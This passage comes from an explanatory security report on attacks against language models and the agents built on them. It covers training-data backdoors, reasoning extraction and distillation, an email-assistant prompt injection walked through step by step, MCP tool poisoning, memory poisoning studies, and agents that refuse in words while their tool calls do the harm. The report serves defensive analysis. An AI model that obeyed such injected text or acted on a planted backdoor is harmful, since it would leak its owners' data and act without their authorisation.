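where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c measure how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, with a much smaller than c. Using the paper's illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L ≈ 3%, and adding 100,000 closely matched clean ones gives L ≈ 76%. The formula fails in one respect, because a large enough quantity of poison sometimes worked with no clean data at all.

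The effect also appeared with a more worrying behaviour, cheating on tests. Clarke and colleagues trained the model on examples of cheating, each under a system prompt that told it to care only about passing, then asked it unrelated questions under the same prompt. Another model judged 6.7% of the answers misaligned, compared with 4.3% before any training. When honest examples under a normal prompt made up four-fifths of the training set, the rate under the test-passing prompt rose to 15.7%, while the rate under the normal prompt hardly changed. Each figure averages the highest rates from three training runs, so the model may have given somewhat fewer misaligned answers by the end of training.

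The two studies seem to conflict, since clean data made little difference in one and was essential in the other. A likely reason is that Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning sets always contained equal numbers of harmful requests with and without the trigger, with a refusal for each one without it, so they already had the contrast that Clarke and colleagues had to add. Clarke and colleagues tested only fine-tuning, and their only models were two small language models and a simple image classifier, so nobody knows how much this matters for a frontier developer.

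### Finding a backdoor

A defender can look for a backdoor in the training data or in the finished model. In the German experiment, a filter would have found only lists of numbers in the data. Training a test model on the suspicious examples alone would also have missed the backdoor, since the behaviour appeared only in the mixture. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that mark where examples came from, such as a supplier's template, before mixing data from several sources. In their number experiments, the backdoor disappeared when they removed the user names, but they have not tested the idea as a defence.

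Testing the finished model works only if the tester happens to try the trigger or something close to it. How close it has to be seems to vary. A prompt resembling the one used in the cheating experiment produced misaligned answers about 10% of the time, so a tester might have noticed them. By contrast, Souly and colleagues' fine-tuned models mostly did not respond to similar-looking triggers.

Further training on clean data may gradually remove a backdoor. In one experiment by Souly and colleagues, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and the backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had planted it. They leave detection to future work, but point out that the defender has the advantage of moving second, because the attacker must commit to the poisoned documents and the developer can then examine both the data and the model for as long as it likes. Chu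 describes a benchmark, BackdoorLLM, that covers eight ways of planting a backdoor, so a detector that did well on it might still miss backdoors planted in other ways.

### Steering an answer

Some attackers can't access the weights or the training data but can influence decoding, the process that turns a model's probabilities into text. They may change how the software samples words, or write the start of the answer themselves, which can work because models usually refuse in the first few words.

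In Kuo and colleagues' tests, a fixed, generic opening only modestly raised the share of harmful requests answered, from 13% to 20% on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 15% to 30% on a 1-billion-parameter one. The fake safety assessment that FAR.AI's testers used against DeepSeek worked far better, so the effect seems to depend heavily on what the opening says. A provider can stop its customers from supplying openings, but nobody can stop an attacker who runs the model on their own computer from doing so.

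### Copying a model through its answers

Other attackers only collect the model's outputs. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the answers of a stronger one, the teacher. Developers routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models, but attackers can use it to copy a model's abilities without permission. The student is unlikely to inherit the teacher's safeguards. The teacher doesn't have to malfunction, since the attacker only needs good answers to a very large number of questions. Any harm depends on who collects the answers and what they do with them.

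Attackers can also try to recover the model's weights or its training text. Some services report a probability with each word, and these probabilities depend on the weights, so an attacker who collects enough of them may be able to calculate part of the weights. Models also memorise some passages from their training data, and an attacker can try to get them to reproduce private or copyrighted ones. Neither attack requires a student model, and extracting training text may need far fewer answers than distillation.

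In 2026 the large American developers began to publish figures on the copying of their models. Google reported a single campaign of more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 16 million exchanges, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese companies: over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. During its campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

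Later figures were larger. Lawfare reported that Anthropic had told US lawmakers in a letter that operators affiliated with Alibaba generated 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5. By September, WDEZ reported, Anthropic was attributing more than 151 million exchanges, starting in May, to operators it linked to Alibaba. The periods overlap, so adding the two figures could count some exchanges twice.

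Individual requests in such a campaign look harmless. According to the letter, there were more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts. That works out to roughly 26 exchanges per account per day, about what a busy customer might send. Anthropic found the earlier campaigns by looking across accounts for shared payment methods, synchronised timing and thousands of variations on the same narrow task. Some copying produces no suspicious pattern for the provider to detect. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes resellers that save their customers' conversations with Claude, without the customers' knowledge, and sell the transcripts to labs. Anthropic also accuses some labs of secretly passing their own users' requests to Claude and keeping the answers.

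Much of this is ordinary fraud using stolen cards and false identities, and ordinary anti-fraud methods apply. Extracting hidden reasoning is different, because the model itself has to reveal it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 2026, describes operators who manipulated its models into reproducing their protected reasoning, without breaking the encryption or entering a database. This resembles the attack on encrypted reasoning blocks that Willison described in August.

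OpenAI has since tightened access, and its *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November, sets out a combination of model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that attempts to extract reasoning on an internal test succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. One new measure drops the stored reasoning whenever someone edits an earlier message in the conversation. O'Shei objects that customers pay for this reasoning and need it to notice when an agent is going wrong. This is a real drawback, since the company running an agent loses an early warning so that the model's developer can protect its property.

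The developers are accusing competitors, so their attributions deserve some caution. Anthropic says its evidence includes network addresses and request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, but outsiders cannot check it. Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI linked part of the campaign it reported to people associated with Moonshot without offering hard evidence. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the American allegations on September 9 as lacking factual and legal grounds, and called distillation a neutral and widely used technique.

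Even if every attribution is right, the number of exchanges a lab collected is weak evidence of how much its model improved. Anthropic argues that the Chinese labs' rapid progress depends in significant part on copying, but establishing this would require comparing models trained with and without the copied answers. OpenAI ran a smaller, related experiment. According to O'Shei, student models that learned coding and security work from exact reasoning outperformed those that learned from summaries, which helps explain why attackers try so hard to get the exact reasoning.

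The table shows how long each attack lasts and whether the deployer, the company that runs the model for its users, can see it. Chu classifies attacks in the weights or training data separately from poisoned agent memory because clearing an agent's memory does not remove them.

| Access | Who can have it | Lasting effect | Can the deployer see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | Permanent in the attacker's copy and any copies of it | No, it happens on the attacker's machines |
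| Closed weights | An insider or intruder who steals them | The same, and the developer cannot recall the copy | Perhaps the theft, but not the later use |
| The model file before installation | A supplier, or an intruder at the supplier | Lasts until someone replaces the file | Only by checking the file's origin or finding the changed behaviour |
| Fine-tuning service | A paying customer | Lasts in that customer's version | The provider can inspect the examples and test the result, but may miss disguised harm |
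| Training data | Someone who publishes on the web, or a data contractor | Present in every copy, unless later training removes it | Rarely, until the trigger appears |
| Decoding | A customer whose service allows it, or anyone running the weights | One answer | Yes, in the logs of a hosted service |
| Answers | Any customer, or a buyer of transcripts | The attacker keeps the copied abilities or text, and the original model is unchanged | Only as a pattern across accounts, and hardly at all if a reseller sold the transcripts |

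## How do attackers exploit the tools, memory and orchestration around a model?

An attacker who wants the contracts held by the email assistant can start with just its owner's email address, because the assistant reads whatever arrives in the owner's inbox. The attacker doesn't need an account with the AI company, a copy of the weights or access to the training data.

### One email through the assistant

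Suppose the attacker sends a message that looks like a supplier's query but includes a passage written for the assistant. The owner then asks the assistant to answer this week's supplier queries, as usual.

1. The mail server accepts the message. Nothing is at fault, because an inbox is supposed to take mail from strangers.
2. The model calls the mail-reading tool, which returns the text of the new messages, including the attacker's. The tool works correctly.
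3. The orchestration code adds that text to the model's context. This is a weakness of the design rather than a bug, since the model has only one input and may not respect the markers that divide it.
4. The model treats the attacker's passage as part of its task and requests a file search for the contracts. This is the model-level failure, and the attack depends on it.
5. The orchestration code checks the request. The tool exists, the request is well formed and the assistant has access to the files, so the code runs the search. The check establishes that the assistant may search, but not that the owner wanted this search.
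6. The contracts enter the context, and the model calls the sending tool to mail them to the attacker. The model fails in the same way as in step 4, because the attacker's passage is still in its input. The tool works as its programmers intended, though the owner gave the assistant more freedom to send files than answering suppliers requires.
7. The model answers the real queries and reports that it has finished. Everything in the report may be true, so the owner has no reason to look further.

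Ruan and colleagues count an indirect injection as successful only if the agent both treats the outside text as authoritative and produces an unauthorised effect.

### Tools from outside suppliers

The tools in this example were trustworthy. Many agents use tools from outside suppliers, which they reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting AI applications to other software. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), monthly downloads of the protocol's software kits had passed 400 million by July, a fourfold increase within the year.

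The supplier of an MCP tool runs a program called a server. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the official specification, describes how applications and servers communicate. The application requests the server's list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the required format of its inputs. The model reads the descriptions, picks a tool and writes the inputs. The application sends these to the server and gives the model the result. Whoever runs the server can therefore put text into the model's context both before any tool runs and afterwards.

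In tool poisoning, an attacker puts malicious instructions in a tool's description. The security firm Invariant Labs coined the term, and *MCPTox* (2025), a benchmark based on real MCP servers, classes the attack as a special form of indirect prompt injection. The instructions take effect while the model is still deciding what to do, so the attack may work without the poisoned tool ever running. All the descriptions share one context, so a sentence in a weather tool's description can change how the model uses the mail tool.

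The tool's result gives attackers a second opportunity. A legitimate tool may return a stranger's email containing instructions, as in the example, while a malicious server can write the instructions itself. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) tested instructions in tool descriptions and in error messages, and found that applications trusted what servers sent without verifying it. One model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, could recognise abnormal instructions in both places. Malicious instructions are easy to hide in error messages because legitimate error messages also contain instructions on what to do next. The MCP specification recommends showing error messages to the model so that it can correct its inputs and try again.

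A malicious server can also return false information with no instructions in it. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a taxonomy of MCP attacks, includes tool output that is correctly formatted but has manipulated content. If an accounts tool returned a false bank account number for a supplier, the email assistant would probably copy it into a reply. A defence against prompt injection would not prevent this, because the model could make the mistake without following any instructions from the tool.

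Inspecting a tool before installing it gives limited protection, because the supplier can change the tool after users have come to trust it. *MCP-DPT* calls this a rug pull. MCP lets a server change its list of tools and notify the application, but the application's developer decides what the user sees. An attacker can also register a tool under the same name as a trusted one, or nearly the same. Under MCP, tool names should be unique within a server but may repeat across servers, and developers should not rely on a server's own name to tell it apart from others.

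### What the protocol authenticates

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has authorization rules that govern who may use a server. The client, the part of the application that talks to the server, presents a token to prove it has permission. MCP's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires the server to reject tokens meant for any other server and forbids it to pass the client's token on to other services. These rules stop a token for a calendar from giving access to a bank account. The specification also allows servers that don't authenticate their callers.

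The token shows that the caller has permission, not that the server's operator is honest. The Model Context Protocol's security group is still working on requirements for proving that a server is authentic, according to its charter. Since July, each request has also carried the client's identity (Model Context Protocol release announcement, 2026), but in the published example this is just a name and version number that the client fills in.

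Servers can label a tool as read-only or destructive, and applications can use the labels to decide when to ask the user for approval. A March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog points out that a server can label a tool read-only and then use it to delete the user's files. The specification therefore tells applications not to trust labels from untrusted servers. According to the post, most applications in practice assume that users trust any server they have installed.

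User approval is also a limited safeguard, because the specification says only that a person "should" always be able to refuse a tool call, which in a technical standard is a recommendation rather than a requirement. According to the same post, developers of autonomous agents tend to see confirmation prompts as friction and prefer to limit what the agent can access.

The server also cannot tell whether a request reflects what the user wants. According to an individual's draft submitted to the IETF, which develops internet standards, the application relies on the server to limit what its tools do, and the server relies on the application to send vetted inputs. Both assumptions often fail, according to the draft, because a model writes the inputs and an attacker may have influenced the model. In the email example, the request that sends the contracts could carry a valid token and pass every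 authentication check.

### Malicious add-ons and ordinary bugs

An attacker who can persuade someone to install a malicious add-on may not need to fool the model. An application can run a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server as a program on the user's computer, often with the same privileges as the application. The protocol's *Security Policy* warns that a malicious server run this way can already execute arbitrary code, and that the connection between the two programs "is not a sandbox". Such a server is ordinary malware, and the usual advice about installing untrusted software applies.

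Other add-ons, often called skills, are partly or wholly text for the model to read. The poisoned skills that Ruan and colleagues describe may still work as advertised. Their tests begin with the poisoned skill already installed, so they don't measure how hard it would be to get a victim to install it.

Legitimate tool servers also have bugs. Corgea, a security vendor, describes one in MCP Inspector, an official tool for developers. Before a fix in 2025, the Inspector accepted commands on the developer's machine without checking who sent them, so a malicious web page could run commands there without manipulating a language model.

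The protocol's authorization rules also address a traditional confused deputy. Some servers act as a go-between for another company's service and use one fixed identity for all their clients. If a user has already approved that identity, an attacker may be able to register a new client and reuse the approval to reach the user's account. The server can prevent this by asking for the user's consent for each new client, and programmers can write a test to confirm that it does. The email assistant is also a confused deputy, but no comparable test can show that the model will never mistake a stranger's text for the owner's instructions.

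Figures on how common these bugs are come mostly from vendors. Identra's *What is MCP security?* cites a 2025 test by Equixly in which 43% of MCP servers had command injection flaws, which let an attacker's input run as a system command. It also cites a search by Knostic that found 1,862 servers exposed to the internet. All 119 that Knostic checked by hand listed their tools for anyone who asked, which is less serious than letting anyone use them. Both sets of figures are more than a year old, and the protocol has since changed.

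Failures to validate input and failures to distinguish input from instructions need different fixes, and the Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) lists them as separate categories.

### One write, many sessions

Memory can make a successful injection last, because a note the email assistant saves after step 4 remains even if the owner deletes the attacker's email.

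A planted record does harm only if the agent stores it, a later task retrieves it and the model acts on it:

P(harm) = P(stored) × P(retrieved, if stored) × P(acted on, if retrieved)

The main studies measured different parts of this product, so their headline percentages are not directly comparable.

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) introduced an attack called MINJA in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*. The attacker is an ordinary user of a shared agent. The agent saves past questions along with its reasoning, and for each new question it retrieves the three to five most similar records as examples to imitate. The attacker asks questions that lead the agent to confuse one patient, product or subject with another, and the agent saves its own mistaken reasoning. When someone else later asks for the first patient's prescription, the agent retrieves these examples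 and may return the second patient's prescription instead.

Dong and colleagues tested a medical agent, a shopping agent and a question-answering agent, running on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. On average, 98.2% of the attacker's questions produced the intended faulty reasoning, which the study counts as a successful injection. More importantly, the agents repeated the error on an average of 76.8% of later questions about the victim. This rate ranged from 57.0% for swapped patient numbers to 98.9% for products on the GPT-4o shopping agent.

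These agents had very few records in their memories. The medical agent began with four, and the attacker's 15 questions were mixed with only 50 ordinary ones. When the researchers increased the ordinary questions from 25 to 100 in a further test, the success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% for patient numbers but stayed above 80% for medications and shopping. A busy service could have many thousands of records, and the study doesn't show whether success rates would fall or stay high at that scale.

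The attack also requires users to share a memory, a design that Dong and colleagues call common in agent research. Their commercial example, ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" setting, is weak because the setting lets OpenAI use conversations for training but doesn't let one user's assistant look things up in another user's memory. The owner of the email assistant doesn't share its notes with strangers, so a MINJA attacker would first have to take over the owner's account. A hospital or company that gives all its staff one agent with a common memory is a more plausible target, because any staff member could be the attacker.

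*InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) allows the attacker only one interaction. The attacker chooses a topic, such as health, and an answer for the agent to give whenever someone asks about it. The planted record contains words typical of the topic so that the memory system will retrieve it. It also contains a string found by gradient search, as in GCG. The search favours strings that work wherever the record appears among the other memories.

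The attacker can't see or edit the memory, but in the main experiments has full access to the model's weights, which is a strong assumption. A string found on one model also worked on larger and fine-tuned models from the same family. Strings optimised for several families at once worked mostly on the models used in the search. The attack therefore mainly threatens agents built on open-weight models or their descendants.

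Tian and colleagues report that the agent retrieved the record in up to 35.4% of cases and that the attack had a success rate of up to 76.6%. Their formal definition of success counts only cases in which the agent retrieved the record. If the 76.6% figure follows that definition, at most about 27% of questions on the topic would have produced the attacker's answer, which is still a high rate for one interaction.

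Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Steering*, studied agents' actions rather than their answers. They stored a preference for a particular tool, cleared the conversation and gave the agent an unrelated, harmless task. Each task offered a safe version of a tool and a risky one labelled as harmful in its description. The agents ran on GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, within two popular agent frameworks.

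The agents chose the risky tool in 97.2–100% of trials when the malicious preference was in memory, and never when the memory was empty or harmless. The percentages match 36 trials for each combination of model and framework, so 97.2% means the attack failed once. In a separate test, users told the agent to stop, but it went back to the risky tool when a later task retrieved the preference.

The default system prompt helped the attacker by telling the agents to put stored preferences ahead of the usual guidelines. Removing that instruction lowered success only to 94.4% on two of the models and left it at 100% on the third. Adding 100 harmless records to the memory also had little effect. But when Xu and colleagues had the conversation summarised before it was saved, as many products do, the malicious preference survived in only 61–64% of trials, and the attack succeeded in all of those.

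All three models are from 2025 and newer ones may resist the attack better, but there is reason to expect the problem to last, because memory is meant to make an agent act on what its user said before. An agent should normally use a tool its user asked for, and nothing in the record shows that someone else planted the request. Xu and colleagues tried storing the developer's rules separately and telling the model that they outrank preferences. This cut the attack's success rate to below 10% in three of the six combinations of model and framework, but left it at 100% in one.

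In all three studies, the attacker can talk to the agent directly. An attacker who can only send email would first need an indirect injection to make the assistant save a note, and that extra step can fail.

### When agents trust each other

Some developers split the work among several agents, partly to limit the damage an injection can do. The email assistant could become a reader that opens mail but can't send anything, and a sender that writes to suppliers but never sees a stranger's message. An injection in the reader would then seem harmless.

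But the sender agent relies on the reader agent's summary to know what to write. If the attacker's passage deceives the reader, the reader may add to its summary that the owner has approved sending the contracts to a new address. The sender has permission to send files, and the request comes from another agent in the system rather than from an outsider, so it sends the contracts. The attacker has then used the permissions of an agent that never read the email. MCP's token rules don't prevent this, because the sender uses its own valid token and only the request passes between the agents.

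The reader model wrongly obeyed the email, and the sender model wrongly accepted the claim of approval. The orchestration also failed, because it didn't pass on that the summary came from untrusted mail. A programmer could fix the orchestration by labeling every message with its origin and requiring the owner's confirmation for any request that came from a stranger.

*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reviews 66 studies and explains how the arrangement of agents affects the spread of an attack. If one agent gives orders to the rest, an attacker who controls it can influence all of them. In a chain, each agent inherits earlier agents' errors. Shared memory can carry an attacker's text to agents that had no contact with its source.

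Letting agents check or outvote one another helps less if the agents tend to make the same mistakes, just as a safeguard classifier helps less if it tends to make the same mistakes as the model it protects. If three agents run the same model on the same text, the same attack may fool all of them.

Researchers have described more of these attacks than they have tested. *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (Ferrag, Tihanyi and colleagues, 2025) catalogues over thirty attack techniques against agents, including attacks on the protocols agents use to communicate with each other. Baek and colleagues examined 22 experimental studies that had published their code or data, and found that most of the evidence concerned single agents. Ling and colleagues call the spread of attacks between agents an emerging concern in a field still dominated by prompt injection and tool hijacking. The case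 for taking attacks between agents seriously currently rests more on how the systems work than on measured success rates.

### Harm from permitted steps

Reading mail, searching files and sending replies are all things the email assistant is supposed to do. A check on each action by itself would pass them all, and the theft consists only in doing them in a certain order for the wrong person. If A is the set of allowed actions and S the set of acceptable sequences, an attacker looks for actions a₁, a₂, …, aₙ such that

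every aᵢ is in A, but (a₁, a₂, …, aₙ) is not in S.

Developers can usually write down A as a list of permissions. S is much harder to write down, because whether a sequence is acceptable depends on what the user wanted.

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a rough test for dangerous combinations of capabilities: an agent is open to data theft if it has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. According to the March post on the Model Context Protocol (MCP) blog, the risk of a mail-search tool therefore depends on what else the agent can use in the same session. The post cites a demonstration in which researchers combined a malicious calendar entry, a calendar server and a tool for running code. MCP makes such combinations easy to assemble, because users routinely connect tools from several suppliers, none of whom knows what the others provide.

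The order of an agent's steps can matter even when it uses the right tools. Xu and colleagues also planted memories meant to make an agent perform required steps in the wrong order, such as making a transfer before the audit that should come first. This worked in 52.8–69.4% of trials. A list of approved tools would not have caught it, because the agent used only tools on the list.

An attacker can also spread the steps over time. Ruan and colleagues tested an attack that divides a malicious goal into a series of plausible requests, in which early requests set up a later one. The attacker in that test is the user, as in the gradual escalation used to jailbreak chatbots, but the attack produces a series of actions rather than an answer.

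### How these attacks differ from direct ones

The table compares the main pipeline attacks with two direct ones.

| Attack | Who is harmed | What the attacker must reach | How long the effect lasts | What traces remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak (direct) | Mostly third parties, if the attacker uses the answer against them | An account | One conversation, though the attacker can reuse the prompt | The whole conversation, in the provider's logs |
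| Poisoned training data (direct) | Anyone who uses the model | Data that the developer will collect | Until later training removes it or someone replaces the model | Few, until the trigger appears |
| Indirect injection | The agent's owner, and people whose data it holds | Anything the agent will read | One task, unless the agent saves the text | The message, and tool calls in the owner's name |
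| Poisoned tool or add-on | Everyone who installs it | A place among the agent's tools | Until someone removes it | The description or code, if the supplier hasn't changed it since |
| Poisoned memory | The owner, or everyone who shares the memory | A way to make the agent save something | Until someone deletes the record | The record, often with no sign of who caused it |
| Attack through another agent | Whoever gave the stronger agent its permissions | Any agent whose messages the stronger one accepts | One task, or longer if the agents share a memory | Messages between agents, if anyone logged them |

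The harm can outlast the attack. Deleting a planted note prevents further theft, but nobody can take back the contracts the assistant has already sent.

Pipeline attacks are also harder to reconstruct than jailbreaks. A provider investigating a jailbreak can find the attacker's words and the model's answer in one log, under one account. In the email theft, the mail company has the message, the company running the agent may have kept the model's context, and the tool suppliers have a series of properly authorised requests. Each record may look normal on its own. Baek and colleagues note that when several agents are involved, a long chain of delegation can hide who originally authorised an action.

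To find out why the model sent the contracts, an investigator needs the exact context the model had at that step, including the tool descriptions and any notes it retrieved. If the company saved only the final answer and a list of tool calls, the investigator may be unable to tell an attack from a mistake by the model.

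## Does a test of the model alone predict how the agent built on it will fare?

For a company choosing a model for the email assistant, testing the model alone takes much less work than testing the assistant. Testing the model involves sending it text and judging its replies, while testing the assistant requires building a mailbox, files and tools, running the task many times and checking what the assistant did.

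Results from testing the model alone should give some indication of how the agent will fare, since the agent runs on the same weights. But the orchestration surrounds the attacker's words with tool descriptions and results from earlier steps, and the harmful output may be a tool call instead of a written answer. The attacker may also be a third party, whereas most jailbreak tests assume that the user is malicious.

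### One model, alone and among six agents

Wicaksono, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, attacked GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, first on its own and then inside an agent system. They drew 50 harmful requests at random from HarmBench and kept the 38 that the model refused when asked directly. Another model then rewrote each request over four rounds based on the target's replies, much as in PAIR. This succeeded on 15 of the 38 requests (39.47%). Nine of the successful prompts used role-play and six claimed authority.

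The agent system analysed sales for an online shop. One agent talked to the user, another managed the final report, and four specialists had tools such as web search and a Python interpreter. Wicaksono and colleagues ran four ordinary queries and saved the full input to each of the 29 model calls. They then added attacks to these inputs and judged the model's responses.

The researchers began with the 15 prompts that had already worked on the model alone. On average, these succeeded 57% of the time when sent as a message from a person, 42% as a message from the AI and 40% as a tool's result. Success rates ranged from 13% at one step to 87% at another, a wider spread than chance would easily produce with 15 prompts. This is the study's best evidence that context matters. Context length did not explain the later results, because success rates were high in some cases and low in others for both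 long and short inputs.

Wicaksono and colleagues also ran new attacks at all 29 steps, using 15 of the 23 requests that had failed against the model alone. This time the attacking model had five rounds of rewriting and could see the agent's context. Some of the requests now succeeded, and the paper calls these weaknesses "agentic-only". The average success rate was 46% at steps that involved a tool call and 37% at the others, a gap of nine percentage points, which the paper reports as a relative increase of 24%.

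### Why 57% is not worse than 39%

The 57% and the 39% have different denominators, so the higher figure doesn't show that the model is easier to break inside an agent. The 39% is a share of all 38 requests, while the 57% covers only the 15 prompts that had already worked. If a prompt that works once always works again, those 15 prompts would have a 100% success rate against the model alone, and moving them into the agent made them much less effective. As a share of the original 38 requests, 57% of the 15 prompts is about 22%.

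The assumption is doubtful, because a model samples its words at random and a prompt may succeed once by luck. Wicaksono and colleagues do not report running the 15 prompts a second time on the model alone. They reran the prompts that had succeeded in the later agent attacks, in identical contexts, and those prompts lost 50–80% of their effectiveness. If the original 15 were equally unstable, 57% might not be a drop.

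Luck could also account for some of the "agentic-only" weaknesses. Suppose every request were equally hard and every round had the same chance of success. Breaking 39.47% of requests in four rounds implies a chance of about 11.8% per round, and five more rounds would break

1 − (1 − 0.118)^5 ≈ 47%

of the survivors, without any agent. That is slightly more than the 37–46% observed. The survivors were probably harder than average, so a second attack on the model alone would probably have broken fewer than 47%, and the agent contexts may well have helped. But the study lacks the rerun that could show it. Each surviving request also faced up to 145 rounds across the 29 steps, against four on the model alone, which makes it unsurprising that some eventually succeeded.

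The results also call for caution because the study tested one small model in one agent system, at a low reasoning setting that may have weakened its refusals. GPT-4o-mini both wrote the attacks and judged them, though only its highest harm score counted as a success. With 15 requests, a single success changes the rate at a step by almost seven percentage points, so the paper's ranking of tools is fragile. The paper calls handing work to another agent the riskiest operation, with a success rate of up to 67%, but its example of a safer tool, at 27%, also hands work to another agent.

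The agents also did not continue after the attack. The results therefore show how readily the model produces harmful output mid-task, but not whether an agent would complete a harmful series of actions.

### Refusing in words and in actions

Earlier studies found that models gave in to harmful requests far more often as agents than as chatbots. According to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), Kumar and colleagues measured a 12% attack success rate for GPT-4o in chat. When the model controlled a browser, asking it directly succeeded 74% of the time, and a combination of attacks succeeded every time. The survey also cites Chiang and colleagues, whose web agent failed to refuse 46.6% of malicious tasks that the model alone had always refused.

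This may be partly because an agent gets several chances to abandon a refusal. *Breaking the Code* (2025) examines coding agents in which the model sometimes refused, received an automatic prompt to continue, and then reinterpreted the request as a demonstration or educational exercise. GPT-4.1 had a lower success rate as an agent, partly because it often stopped to ask for clarification and nobody was there to answer in the automated test. In many of these cases it changed no files, but a judge reading the whole transcript found that it had complied in about 35% of cases. The result therefore depended on whether the testers counted willingness or finished work.

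Jailbreaks for chatbots can work on agents too. In *AgentHarm* (2024), an adapted jailbreak template reduced Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusal rate on harmful tasks to 16%. On the tasks it didn't refuse, the model scored 81.9%, almost the same as its 82% on harmless ones, so the jailbreak had not made it less competent. A jailbreak found in a chat test is therefore a reason for concern about an agent, though the agent may also have weaknesses that the chat test missed.

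These models are now old. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, ran a more controlled comparison, though on small or older open-weight models. They wrote 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, each in three matching versions, one for chat, one for a model with tools, and one with both tools and jailbreak-style pressure. They used twenty rules, written as code, to decide whether a tool call was unsafe. One type of rule caught calls that left a required approval blank or filled it with an instruction to skip approval. On harmless requests, the rules wrongly flagged only 1.4–3.4% of runs.

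The table gives the results without jailbreak-style pressure. The first three columns of figures come from Gupta and colleagues. The last column is x, the unsafe share of requests not refused in chat, calculated from u = r·d + (1 − r)·x, where r is the share of requests refused in chat, d is the unsafe share of those same requests with tools, and u is the unsafe share of all requests.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe tool calls, all requests | Unsafe, if refused in chat | Unsafe, if not refused in chat |
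|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 54% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 35% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 29% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 17% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 11% | 10% | 14% |

For Llama and Gemma, a refusal in chat goes with roughly half the risk of an unsafe tool call. For Qwen, it makes little difference. Qwen had the second-highest refusal rate in chat but the worst record with tools, so someone choosing between these models by their chat refusals could easily have picked the wrong one.

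A model may also make few unsafe calls because it uses tools less in general. Command R called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also called tools on only 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama. A developer who got it to use tools more often might end up with a more dangerous agent.

The system prompt also had a large effect. Among requests the models refused in chat, adding explicit safety reminders to a neutral system prompt cut Gemma's unsafe rate from 25% to 3% and Llama's from 37% to 11%, but hardly changed Mistral's. Two companies using the same model could therefore get quite different results just because they wrote different instructions.

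Gupta and colleagues then looked for an explanation inside the models by measuring activity along the direction associated with refusal, the same kind of signal that Kuo and colleagues removed from open models. The signal was weaker when tools were present in four of the five models. In all five, it helped predict unsafe calls, with a randomly chosen unsafe case having a weaker signal than a randomly chosen safe one 76–86% of the time. But the weakened signal seems to be only part of the cause, because restoring it to its chat level prevented between 13% and 90% of unsafe calls, depending on the model, and did so mostly by stopping the model from using tools at all.

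The chat versions never mention tools, while the other versions name specific ones, and this difference in wording could account for some of the gap. The agents tested also had no memory, planning component or further orchestration.

The design builds on *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026), an earlier study with a confusingly similar title. That study tested six models and found cases in which a model refused in its text while its tool calls carried out the forbidden action. It found 219 such cases even under system prompts that stressed safety. A tester who read only the text would have counted them all as refusals.

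### Jailbreaks and injections on the same model

Apart from the tool messages in the GPT-OSS tests, all the comparisons with tools so far concern harmful requests from the user. To learn whether resistance to jailbreaks predicts resistance to indirect injection, we can compare figures in system cards, the reports that developers publish on new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives figures for both kinds of resistance, though Fable 5.2 has since succeeded that model (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

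In the chat test, Gray Swan's automated attacker tried to get answers to 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use ones, which have both harmful and legitimate uses. It got useful answers to two, both dual-use. Before Anthropic switched on its injection detectors, a version of the attacker trained for prompt injection succeeded against Fable 5.1 as a coding agent in 56.87% of attempts and in 38 of 40 scenarios.

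That contrast exaggerates the difference between chat and agents. Gray Swan trained the injection attacker on the same 40 scenarios used in the test and gave it 200 attempts at each. Anthropic considers these conditions far more generous than a real attacker would have. On a fixed benchmark of 1,804 attacks chosen from Gray Swan's public contests, the chance of a successful injection against Fable 5.1 was 0.1% with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. The model's injection rate can thus be below 1% or above 50%, depending on the attacker and the task.

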